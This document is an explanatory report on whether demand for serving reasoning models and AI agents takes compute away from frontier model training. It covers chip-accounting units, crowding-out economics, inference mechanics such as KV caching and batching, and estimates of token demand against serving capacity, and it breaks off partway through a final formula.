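# Demand for running reasoning models and agents, and the compute left for frontier training

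## The uses that compete for a developer's chips

Companies that build large AI models need specialised computer chips both to make new models and to run the ones they already have. The chips are expensive, the same ones can often do either job, and since 2025 several developers have said that they do not have enough of them. This raises the question of whether serving users takes up computing power, or compute, that would otherwise go into the next frontier model, meaning the next one at the limit of what anybody can build. At least seven uses compete for a developer's chips, and some of them are easy to misclassify.

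### Training and inference

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training sets the weights. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Models read and write text in units called tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word.

Training begins with pretraining. The model predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of existing text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Because the text already exists, the chips can process every position in a passage at once, which keeps them busy. A large run uses thousands of chips together for weeks or months. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that pretraining takes months of planning and dedicated reservations of hardware.

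Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The developer gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and the model makes many attempts, known as rollouts. A grader scores each attempt, perhaps by running the program's tests, and the training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. The updated model then attempts the next batch of tasks.

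In reinforcement learning, the model generates rollouts one token at a time, just as it generates answers for customers, so a good part of what a developer calls training is inference. Generating rollouts also uses the chips less fully than pretraining does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining reaches 15 to 35 percent of a chip's theoretical top speed and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20 percent. Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10 percent, so these figures are rough assumptions rather than measurements.

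Inference is therefore a broader term than serving, which means inference for outside users, whether or not they pay. A chip running a model may be answering a customer or helping to train the next model.

### Seven claims on the same chips

Chan and colleagues propose that developers track how much compute goes to each stage of training, to evaluation, to experiments, to AI agents that staff use, and to outside customers. With data generation added, and with outside users divided into those who pay and those who do not, the list looks like this:

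| Use | What the chips do | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Pretrain the model that the developer will release, and carry out its later training | Research compute |
| Experiments | Test ideas in smaller runs; train models that never come out | Research compute |
| Data generation | Run existing models to write material for later training | Research compute |
| Evaluation | Run a model through tests of its abilities and its safety | Research compute |
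| Internal research agents | Run models that write code and carry out experiments for staff | Research compute |
| Serving paying customers | Answer subscribers, and other companies' software that calls the model | Serving |
| Serving free users | Answer people who pay nothing | Serving |

Research compute is all the compute that goes into developing models. When people talk about the cost of training a model, they often mean only the final run, but Denain and Wu found that final runs took a minority of research compute spending at all three companies they could examine, OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes to exploration. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, developers often speak of "derisking runs", which are experimental runs that prepare for the final one. If growth in serving leaves a developer short of chips, it could therefore keep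 all the compute for its final run and still do less research, because it has dropped experiments.

Besides serving, three other uses in the table consist mostly of inference, namely data generation, evaluation and internal agents. So if a company announces that inference takes up a growing share of its chips, that doesn't necessarily mean that serving customers does.

Developers also run models to monitor other models, which doesn't fit neatly into one category. The newsletter The Rundown AI reports an OpenAI estimate that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads. The extra compute belongs with serving when the monitored model is serving a customer, and with research when it is doing research for staff.

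### Units, and a conversion

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A training run requires some total number of FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, which many developers bought in 2023 and 2024, can reach 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with less precise 8-bit numbers.

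Developers use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does this by dividing each chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's. Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 1,299 trillion FLOP per second, counts as about two thirds of an H100.

Companies more often report their computing capacity in gigawatts, the electrical power that their data centres can draw. OpenAI reported about 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval is wide partly because newer chips do more work per watt. By Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt of Trainium2 chips provides about 750,000 H100-equivalents, and a gigawatt of the Nvidia and Google chips in use at the time provides nearly a million. The conversion also depends on whether a company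 counts only the power for its computing equipment or includes cooling and the rest of the building.

The last unit is money, which is useful because it appears in accounts, but a dollar buys some developers more compute than others. Epoch AI suspects that Google DeepMind, which mostly uses Google-designed chips and pays no cloud company a profit, gets an H100-equivalent for less than a dollar an hour. Epoch estimates that Anthropic paid nearly twice that in 2024.

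Gigawatts and H100-equivalents measure a stock, which is what a developer has on a given day, while FLOP and dollars usually measure a flow, which is what it used over a period. The two are easy to confuse, and the error can be large. For example, press reports put Anthropic's 2024 spending on cloud compute at $2.5 billion. At Epoch AI's middle price estimate of $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour, one H100-equivalent cost about $17,000 for the full year, so $2.5 billion paid for about 146,000 of them. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 at the end of December. Both numbers can be right, because the company was adding chips throughout the year, and those that arrived in November could have been used for two months at most. Multiplying the December stock by twelve months would overstate the year's compute by more than 40 percent.

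Getting from chips to FLOP takes one more factor, utilisation, the fraction of top speed that the chips really achieve:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{top speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

At 25 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 146,000 H100s would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. At 10 percent, within the range Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, they would perform about 4.6 × 10²⁶ for the same bill. A developer that moves chips from pretraining to rollouts will therefore seem to be training less if training is measured in FLOP, even though its spending has not changed. Denain and Wu give a similar warning about experiments, where chips sit idle between runs, jobs fail and researchers stop to debug. Chip time is usually the better measure of crowding out, because a chip running one job, however inefficiently, is not free for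 another.

### Where the chips come from

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic has more recently added SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, as a supplier. It has also begun a programme called Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as Anthropic setting up its own data centres, but partners will find the sites and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them for $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

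Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs each get a share of the enormous number of chips their parent companies own. The size of that share is hard to tell from outside. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but the figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Unlike OpenAI, these laboratories also compete for chips with their parent companies' other businesses. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2025 served its cloud business, which rents chips to Anthropic and other firms. Meta needs a great many chips for the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. If Google DeepMind's researchers run short of chips, the cause could be demand from Gemini's users, but it could equally be demand from a cloud customer or the search engine.

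Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. Epoch AI points out that the developer may have no operational control over the chips that run these services, in which case it could not switch them to research. Anthropic pays for this compute and books the revenue, while OpenAI has not paid for the compute behind Microsoft's service. Including or excluding these chips changes the estimate of a developer's compute by perhaps 10 to 25 percent.

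Developers must commit early, however they get their chips. Someone has to find a site, secure electricity, put up the building and wait for the hardware. Epoch AI assumes that chips take one and a half to six months to start running after Nvidia books the sale. Meta signed a large contract with CoreWeave in 2025, and the capacity was apparently still arriving in early 2026. Anthropic has already signed for capacity that will start between 2028 and 2031, at a cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, according to Forlini.

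In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, an article on the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, Kahn (2026) points out that the company owes much of the money for its compute however little its customers use, while many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Kahn is concerned that demand might fall, but the same mismatch causes trouble when demand rises faster than the developer expected. The number of chips depends largely on orders placed a year or more earlier, and usage can climb within weeks, so for a while the developer has to serve the extra users with chips it ordered without planning for them. Research and serving are most likely to compete for chips during this period, because over several years the developer can order more for both.

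### Why the question arose in 2025

Until the mid-2020s, answering one query took almost no compute compared with training the model. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two FLOP per parameter (a single weight) for each token it reads or writes, and training takes about six per parameter for each token of training text. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A 500-token answer from that model takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, excluding the reading of the question. The developer could give 90 billion such answers before serving used as much compute as pretraining.

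A service with hundreds of millions of users could reach ninety billion questions if each user asked a few hundred. Inference also tends to use chips less fully than pretraining does, so it would match pretraining in chip-hours before it did in FLOP. Still, a developer could plan for the compute that serving required, and Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI still used more compute for research than for inference in 2024.

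Jobs became longer with reasoning models and agents, which process many more tokens per request than a chat model does. A reasoning model writes a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. An agent works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a code editor and rereading a growing record of what it has done. In the calculation above, multiplying the tokens per request by any factor divides the 90 billion by the same factor. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and inference.

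Research began to use more inference at the same time. Developers teach models to reason and act as agents largely through reinforcement learning, in which the rollouts are long reasoning traces and agent sessions. Training a model to give longer answers therefore requires more inference, even before any customer uses the model.

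## What it means for serving to crowd out training

In economics, government borrowing crowds out private investment when it raises interest rates and some firms can no longer afford to borrow. Those firms may still invest more than they did last year, but they invest less than they would have if the government had borrowed less. The worry about serving and training is similarly that companies use less compute for training than they would if demand for serving were lower. People often support this worry with figures that don't measure that difference, such as the percentage of a company's chips that run models for customers.

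### Three senses

"Serving crowds out training" can mean at least three things:

- **Share:** serving takes a growing fraction of the developer's compute.
- **Absolute:** the amount of research compute falls.
- **Counterfactual:** the next training run is smaller or later than it would have been with less demand from users.

A hypothetical developer shows how much these can differ. It starts with 1.0 million chips and uses 30 percent of them for serving. A year later it has 2.0 million and uses half of them for serving. The last two rows of the table show what would have happened if user demand had stayed weak.

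| Millions of chips | Total | Serving | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Second year | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second year with weak demand, same purchases | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Second year with weak demand, smaller purchases | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Serving has crowded out training in the share sense, since its share rose from 30 to 50 percent, but not in the absolute sense, since research gained 300,000 chips. In the counterfactual sense, the answer depends on how many chips the developer would have bought without the users. If it would have had 2.0 million anyway, serving users took 0.7 million from research. If weak demand would have led it to buy only enough to reach 1.2 million, research has 100,000 more chips because of the users. Economists call the equivalent effect of government spending "crowding in".

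The size of the loss also depends on how weak serving demand is in the hypothetical case. If serving had kept its 30 percent share of the 2.0 million chips, research would have had 1.4 million, and the loss would be 0.4 million rather than 0.7 million.

The general rule is short. Let ΔS be the extra chips that serving takes because demand is higher, and ΔK the extra chips that the developer obtains because demand is higher. Then

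$$\text{change in research chips} = \Delta K - \Delta S$$

In the example, ΔS is 0.7 million, while ΔK is either zero or 0.8 million. Research keeps the same number of chips if each extra serving chip leads the developer to order exactly one more. Here that means the developer would have stopped at 1.3 million chips without the users. A company's accounts can't show where it would have stopped, because they record only the orders it placed.

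The share and absolute senses are easier to measure, but fast growth distorts both. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory whose compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much compute after half a year. Even a falling share can provide more compute. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. A developer whose chips quadrupled in a year could cut research's share from 70 percent to 17.5 percent without reducing the number of chips used for research. While compute grows this fast, a developer could therefore shift much of its research share to serving without meeting the absolute test for crowding out.

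Even if serving leaves research with fewer chips than it would otherwise have had, the final training run need not shrink, because the developer can cut experiments instead. If the invented developer's final run needs 0.4 million chips for three months, it fits whether research has 1.0 million chips or 1.7 million. The run might still come later or produce a worse model, because researchers would have tried fewer ideas.

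Gan's model gives one way to estimate the delay. In its main scenario, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so halving the compute cuts the speed by about 29 percent. With 1.0 million chips instead of 1.7 million, research would run at about 77 percent of the speed, and ten months of work would take thirteen. The square root is an assumption, and Gan uses it to study whether compute for safety research should come from serving customers or from making models more capable, rather than to estimate this delay. But some diminishing return seems likely, so a large loss of chips can cause a much smaller loss of progress.

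### The short run and the long run

The two rows with weak demand apply over different lengths of time. Over a few months, a developer's chip supply depends largely on earlier orders, which it must pay for even if customers leave, as Kahn observed of Anthropic. The developer would therefore still have had the chips this quarter if fewer people had used its models. Over this period, the right comparison is with 2.0 million chips, and research could have used nearly every chip that serves users, provided the chip is suited to research.

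Developers can add a little compute at short notice if they pay more for it, so ΔK isn't quite zero even in the short run. Anthropic buys additional short-term compute when demand is high. It spent $5.0 billion on this in the third quarter of 2026, and said the compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts (quoted in *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). But this spending hurts research, because it leaves the developer less money to buy cheaper chips for later use.

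Over several years, how many chips a developer orders depends on how much revenue it expects. The Decoder reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he could buy $1 trillion of compute starting at the end of 2027, but that nothing could save the company if its revenue then came to only $800 billion. Fortune (2026) also reported him as saying that Anthropic spends cautiously because a slight miscalculation could ruin it. A company that reasons like this would buy fewer chips if it expected fewer customers, so the row with 1.2 million chips becomes the more realistic comparison.

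Developers order chips before the users arrive, so whether serving crowds out training depends on how demand compares with the forecast. A developer that correctly expects to need 1.0 million chips for serving can buy them in advance without changing its research plans. One that overestimates demand will have extra chips for research but may struggle to pay for them. One that underestimates demand may have to shrink this year's training run, though revenue from the additional users could pay for a larger run next year.

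### One developer and the whole industry

A single developer can also get more chips by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half, so there was a lot of compute outside these companies to bid for.

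But chips that one company obtains are unavailable to others. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that belonged to its rival xAI. This gave Anthropic more compute but didn't change the world's supply. The same is true of the chips that Google rents to Anthropic, which Epoch AI leaves out of its estimate for Google DeepMind because Google's own laboratory can't use them. If Anthropic serves customers on chips that their owner would otherwise have used for training, serving at one developer has crowded out training at another, even though Anthropic's own split between serving and research wouldn't show it.

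Serving can also crowd out training at other organizations by raising the price of compute. Anthropic calls the market for compute "intensely competitive" in its share prospectus and, as Forlini reports, adds that suppliers who are also its competitors could put their own needs first. The hourly price of an AI chip rose about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. After such a rise, a university laboratory with a fixed budget would get about 23 percent fewer chip-hours, even if it had no users. This is the closest parallel to government borrowing, which crowds out private investment by raising interest rates.

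AI companies can't keep increasing their share of compute forever by outbidding other buyers. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 percent within five years. After that, their growth would depend almost entirely on how fast the industry could make chips and build data centres. Total compute is fixed in the short run, and higher revenue can increase it only as fast as companies build new capacity.

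### When research crowds out serving

The opposite can also happen. In the reverse case, research takes chips that users want, and usage limits are the result.

Suppose that users of the invented developer want enough output to occupy 1.4 million chips in the second year, but the developer still gives them 1.0 million. It has to cap their usage, raise its prices or let the service slow down. Because the developer keeps chips for research, users get 0.4 million fewer than they would if it served everybody in full. Research still has 0.7 million fewer chips than it would if demand were weak and the developer had bought the same number. Both comparisons are correct because they use different baselines.

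A usage limit shows that users want more than they are getting. That is equally consistent with a developer whose research is short of chips and one that has protected its research at users' expense. Anthropic's prospectus gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. In it, the company says demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity, yet less than a third of its compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

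### The argument in four premises

The claim that serving holds back the next frontier model is a claim in the counterfactual sense. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

- **P1.** Demand for serving has outgrown capacity.
- **P2.** The same chips could train models.
- **P3.** When users and research both want a chip, developers give it to users.
- **P4.** Revenue from serving does not replace that chip before the next run.
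- **Conclusion.** Serving limits the next run.

The argument needs all four premises. For instance, if there is no compute shortage, nobody has to choose between users and research. If P3 is false, the shortage falls on users rather than research.

The broadest evidence for P1 comes from growth rates. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model. That capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens Google processes and an outside estimate for all providers had both been growing about tenfold a year. If both trends continued, demand would nearly triple relative to capacity each year.

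It is harder to say whether demand had already overtaken supply. Epoch AI estimated that capacity at the end of 2025 was 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second, with the low figure for very long requests, and that demand was 200 million to 4 billion. Capacity may have been ample for short questions but too small for long agent sessions. The comparison is also uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models in use are, and a small model needs far less compute per token. Evidence against P1 would include idle serving chips, falling chip rents, or developers relaxing usage limits without adding chips or making their models cheaper to run.

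On P2, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" in the filing that Gan quotes, and says that research, customers and its own staff all draw on it. But it also warns there that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. P2 would fail for any serving chips that a developer can't reassign, perhaps because a cloud company controls them or because they are in sites too small or too scattered for a large training run. P2 also requires that research can use the chips. More chips won't speed up a run that is waiting for data or for engineers to fix a fault.

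P3 is about whether serving or training gets an additional chip when both could use it, which the overall split doesn't show. A developer might plan to give users half its chips and then refuse to add more, however long users have to wait. That would refute P3, as would a developer tightening usage limits to start a training run on time. Developers pausing or shrinking research jobs to keep their services running would support P3.

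The most direct challenge to P4 is that profits from serving could pay for more training. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that compute costs roughly $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. If those figures are right, a megawatt of serving pays for itself and another 2.3 to 4 megawatts, before salaries and other costs, so ΔK could be several times ΔS. But $50 million is the top of the range for one company, and the calculation assumes that there are more chips to buy. If every developer has the same profits to spend and the supply of chips is fixed, much of the money will go to higher rents for compute.

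P4 also depends on when replacement chips arrive. If the next run starts in four months and new chips take a year to arrive, even a very profitable service can't replace the chips in time, although it may pay for a larger run later. Developers can avoid this delay by renting chips at short notice, or by raising money against expected revenue and ordering early. Refuting P4 for a particular run would require showing that serving revenue, or money raised against it, paid for chips that were working before the run began, and that research received at least as many of those chips as serving had taken.

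## How reasoning and agents raised the demand for serving compute

Whether demand for serving has outgrown capacity depends on how many tokens each job uses and how much compute each token takes. Agents have greatly increased the number of tokens per job, but most of the extra tokens are text that the chips have already processed, and processing it again takes far less compute than processing new text. Token counts that ignore this difference can make demand look much larger than it is.

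### What chips do with a request

A model handles a request in two stages. The first, prefill, processes the whole input at once. For every input token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the chips keep in memory in a store called the KV cache. In the second stage, decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, and for each new token it looks up the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

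Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the arithmetic for each token as the sum of two parts. In simplified form,

$$\text{FLOP per token} \approx 2N + k \times \text{context length}$$

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for the token. The second part is attention, the looking up of earlier tokens, and it grows with the number of tokens there are to look up. The constant k depends on the model's design.

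Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Epoch AI's example, the open model Kimi K2.6, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. For a model of roughly that shape, with 60 layers and 64 attention heads of width 128, Epoch AI's version of the formula gives a k of about 2 million. Attention then takes as much arithmetic as everything else at a context of about 33,000 tokens, and nearly four times as much at 119,000. The rule of thumb of two FLOP per parameter therefore works for short chats but greatly underestimates the arithmetic in long agent sessions.

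Arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, usually limits decode. Chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory before they can calculate. One fetch serves thousands of input tokens in prefill but only one token per user in decode, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time during decode waiting for data.

Epoch AI estimates how long a rack of 72 GB200 chips, from the Nvidia generation after the H100's, Blackwell, would spend reading memory and doing arithmetic to serve Kimi K2.6 to a single user. The model's weights fill 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading them all once takes 0.87 milliseconds. The simplified estimate assumes the rack does this for every token it generates. If the user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, the memory would be busy for 868 milliseconds and the arithmetic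 units for about 1.5 milliseconds.

### What makes serving cheaper

Providers batch their users, decoding for many of them together so that each fetch of the weights yields one token for every user. With 869 users on the rack, the 868 milliseconds come to about one millisecond each, and the arithmetic units are as busy as the memory. Adding more users beyond that point slows everyone down without producing more tokens per second.

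Batching works less well with long contexts, because users share the weights but each has a separate KV cache. At a context of 8,500 tokens, Kimi K2.6's cache takes up about 280 megabytes per user, and the chips must read it for every token they generate. Reading the caches of 1,800 users takes as long as reading the weights. At 119,000 tokens, each cache takes up about 4.2 gigabytes, so reading the caches of only 120 users takes that long. Kimi K2.6's cache is relatively small because the model stores keys and values in compressed form, which requires three to four times as much attention arithmetic during decode.

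Two other techniques use the idle arithmetic units. In chunked prefill, servers start on the next users' prefill while they decode for the current ones. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass and keeps those that match what it would have generated. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding triples the speed of decode at a given batch size. But it doesn't speed up prefill, and it stops helping once the arithmetic units are busy, so the overall gain is 1.6 to 2 times.

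Prompt caching matters most for agents. The provider keeps the KV cache after a request ends, and if the next request begins with the same text, the chips skip the prefill for that part. The customer's token count stays the same. *FlowPlan* (2026) notes that caching can make repeated text cheaper, but the agent still sends it with every call. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, put the price of a cached token at about a tenth of a fresh one. The chips still have to read the cached text's keys and values for each token they generate, and the cache takes up memory between requests.

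Agent sessions often occupy memory while idle between a user's messages. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers a day of traffic from three commercial agents, whose sessions spent far more time idle, with their state preserved, than working. If the provider clears the cache to make room, the chips must prefill the whole history again when the user comes back. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, tokens processed again after such cache misses outnumbered new ones by 3.8 to 1. Liu, Qiu and colleagues found in *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (2026) that about 90 percent of the input to GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, came from the cache while the agent was working. The figure fell to 55 percent when the user gave a new instruction and to 8 percent when the user switched to another model.

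### A chat, a reasoning answer and an agent

Suppose the 32-billion-parameter model above does three jobs. It answers one 500-token question in 300 tokens and another in 10,000 tokens, nearly all of them a reasoning trace. Then it works as an agent for 50 steps, starting with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each step adds 1,750 tokens to its history, about the average that Zhu and colleagues found. The model writes 200 of these, and the rest are tool outputs, such as file contents or error messages.

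An agent that starts with c tokens and adds a tokens at each of n steps sends the model

$$nc + \frac{a\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens in total. Here that is 3.1 million, although the history itself never exceeds 106,000. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so an agent that takes 100 steps instead of 50 sends 3.4 times as much.

| Job | Input tokens | Output tokens | FLOP without caching | FLOP with perfect caching |
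|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 500 | 300 | 5 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Reasoning answer | 500 | 10,000 | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Agent, 50 steps | 3.1 million | 10,000 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

Without caching, the agent takes about 8,000 times as much arithmetic as the chat to carry out one instruction from one user. Perfect caching cuts this to about 340 times as much.

The reasoning answer uses only 15 times as much FLOP as the chat in this table, but that understates the chip time it needs, because nearly all of its tokens come from decode, where chips use their arithmetic units least fully. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) studied 6.1 billion requests to a platform that runs mostly open models. The time a request took depended almost entirely on the length of its output, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was the slowest of the three models they examined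 closely.

### Measured tokens per job

Real traffic shows the same pattern. *DualMap* (2026) describes a set of ordinary chatbot requests that averaged 12,035 input tokens, about 40 percent of them cached, and 343 output tokens. The inputs are so long because each request also includes the earlier conversation.

Liu and colleagues studied records of 3.2 million Copilot users from one week in June 2026. The average turn, meaning one instruction from the user and everything the agent does before it hands control back, took 6.6 calls to the model. Zhu and colleagues collected a smaller but more detailed dataset from 43 developers, including themselves, who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for their daily work between September 2025 and June 2026. The table gives averages per user message, and its last row gives the totals for the whole dataset divided by the number of instructions.

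| Traffic | Input tokens | Input tokens not cached | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 12,000 | 7,200 | 340 |
| GitHub Copilot agent | 582,500 | 37,200 | 4,000 |
| Claude Code and Codex | about 1.4 million | about 59,000 | about 4,700 |

One instruction to the Copilot agent uses as much total input as 48 chatbot requests, as much uncached input as five, and as much output as twelve. The gap between these figures explains much of the disagreement about how much compute agents need. The compute an instruction actually requires is somewhere between that of five and 48 chatbot requests, because each new token must attend to a very long history even when that history is cached.

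The Copilot figures leave out reasoning tokens, which made up 41 percent of the Codex output that Zhu and colleagues recorded. The table they come from also gives a median of 227,600 input tokens per turn, while the same paper's text gives 160,200.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a far wider gap. Agents based on eight models worked on 500 real software problems and used 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding chat with several exchanges, and 3,500 times as many as a short reasoning problem. The paper's abstract gives 1,000 for both ratios. These ratios also count total tokens, and most of the agents' input was cached. The reasoning problems were small exercises in predicting what a few lines of code would do, so the second ratio is a poor guide to how agents compare with models that think for 10,000 tokens.

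Figures for single requests don't show this growth. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the median output fell from a few hundred tokens in April 2025 to under 100 a year later. Agents split their writing into many short calls. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the median call read 119,000 cached tokens and 875 new ones, then produced 214. A provider could therefore see the output per request shrink while the compute per job multiplied.

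### How much the newest chips could serve

Epoch AI scaled up its calculation for one rack to all the world's Blackwell chips. At the end of 2025 there were 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million of the faster GB300s, which together made up about 40 percent of the world's AI compute. The estimate assumes that every chip served Kimi K2.6 in racks of 72, and that each user received at least 35 tokens a second.

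Each request in the model has 1,000 output tokens and one of three input lengths. The shortest, 8,000 tokens, is a little above the 6,000 average on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Coding requests average closer to 25,000, and Epoch AI added a case of 128,000 for long agent sessions. The model includes chunked prefill and speculative decoding.

Chips never perform as well as their specifications, so Epoch AI corrected its predictions by comparing them with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same core design, from a public collection kept by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The uncorrected predictions overestimated the test results fivefold on average, though by less where throughput was high. The predictions fit best when Epoch AI assumed that the chips reached 65 percent of their stated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their stated memory bandwidth,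 with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowered the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The highest-throughput tests were on systems much smaller than a full rack, so the worldwide figures extrapolate well beyond the data.

The calibrated results are in the second column below. The third multiplies them by the input length.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output | Output tokens a second | Input tokens a second |
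|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 150 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 64 billion |

Output capacity falls by a factor of 40 from the first row to the last, while the total amount the chips read falls by only 60 percent. In the last row, the chips spend most of their time on prefill. Attention accounts for the remaining loss, because the compute it needs for a whole input grows with the square of the input's length.

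The lowest figure, 0.5 billion, is probably too pessimistic for real agents. Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange, so the chips prefill all 128,000 tokens from scratch. The coding agents in Zhu and colleagues' data read 294 input tokens for each token they wrote, but only 12.5 of the 294 were uncached. Measured by uncached input, they fall between Epoch AI's first two cases. Capacity for such work must be lower than those cases suggest, because attending to long histories takes chip time and idle sessions occupy memory, but it should still be well above 0.5 billion.

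### How many tokens people use

In May 2026 Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That is about 1.2 billion a second, very likely counting both input and output. At eight input tokens to one output token, about 130 million tokens a second would be output. Much of the total comes from the summaries above Google's search results, which probably don't need a model as large as Kimi K2.6.

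Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or 5 billion a second. This estimate also counts both input and output tokens, but Epoch AI compares it directly with its capacity figures, which count only output, and concludes that the chips could meet the demand in the short and medium cases. Converting the estimate to output tokens first makes the margin much wider. At 8 input tokens per output token, demand would be about 0.56 billion output tokens a second, and the chips could produce 20 billion, or 36 times as much. Even at 128 input tokens per output token, demand would be about 39 million output tokens a second against a capacity of 500 million.

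The evidence for a shortage comes mainly from Epoch AI's third approach, which estimates demand if software engineers everywhere used AI as heavily as those at the largest technology companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. At 25 input tokens to one output token, that is about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. There are about 30 million software engineers, and 47 percent of those surveyed in 2025 used AI daily. Multiplying these figures gives a potential demand of 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, which Epoch AI warns would be hard to meet with Blackwell chips at the longest context length.

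The demand figure in this comparison assumes 25 input tokens for each output token, while the capacity figure assumes 128. If the ratio for demand were also 128 to 1, Meta's 60 trillion tokens would contain a fifth as much output, and the low end of the range would fall to about 30 million tokens a second. At the ratio of 294 to 1 that Zhu and colleagues measured, it would fall to about 13 million.

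Apple and Meta are not typical either. The $300 is a ceiling rather than an average. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Meta employee had built a dashboard where staff could compete to use the most tokens. It is unclear whether that contest affected the 60 trillion figure. The paper studied 584 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, in the summer of 2026. About 30 percent of them had no recorded use of coding agents. Among the rest, token use at the 90th percentile was 71 times that at the 10th. Because use varies so much within one company, a few enthusiastic firms are a poor guide to the other 14 million or so engineers who use AI every day.

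### When demand would overtake capacity

Fast growth could close even a wide gap. If capacity C starts above demand D, and they multiply by g_C and g_D each year, they meet after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/D)}{\ln(g_D/g_C)}$$

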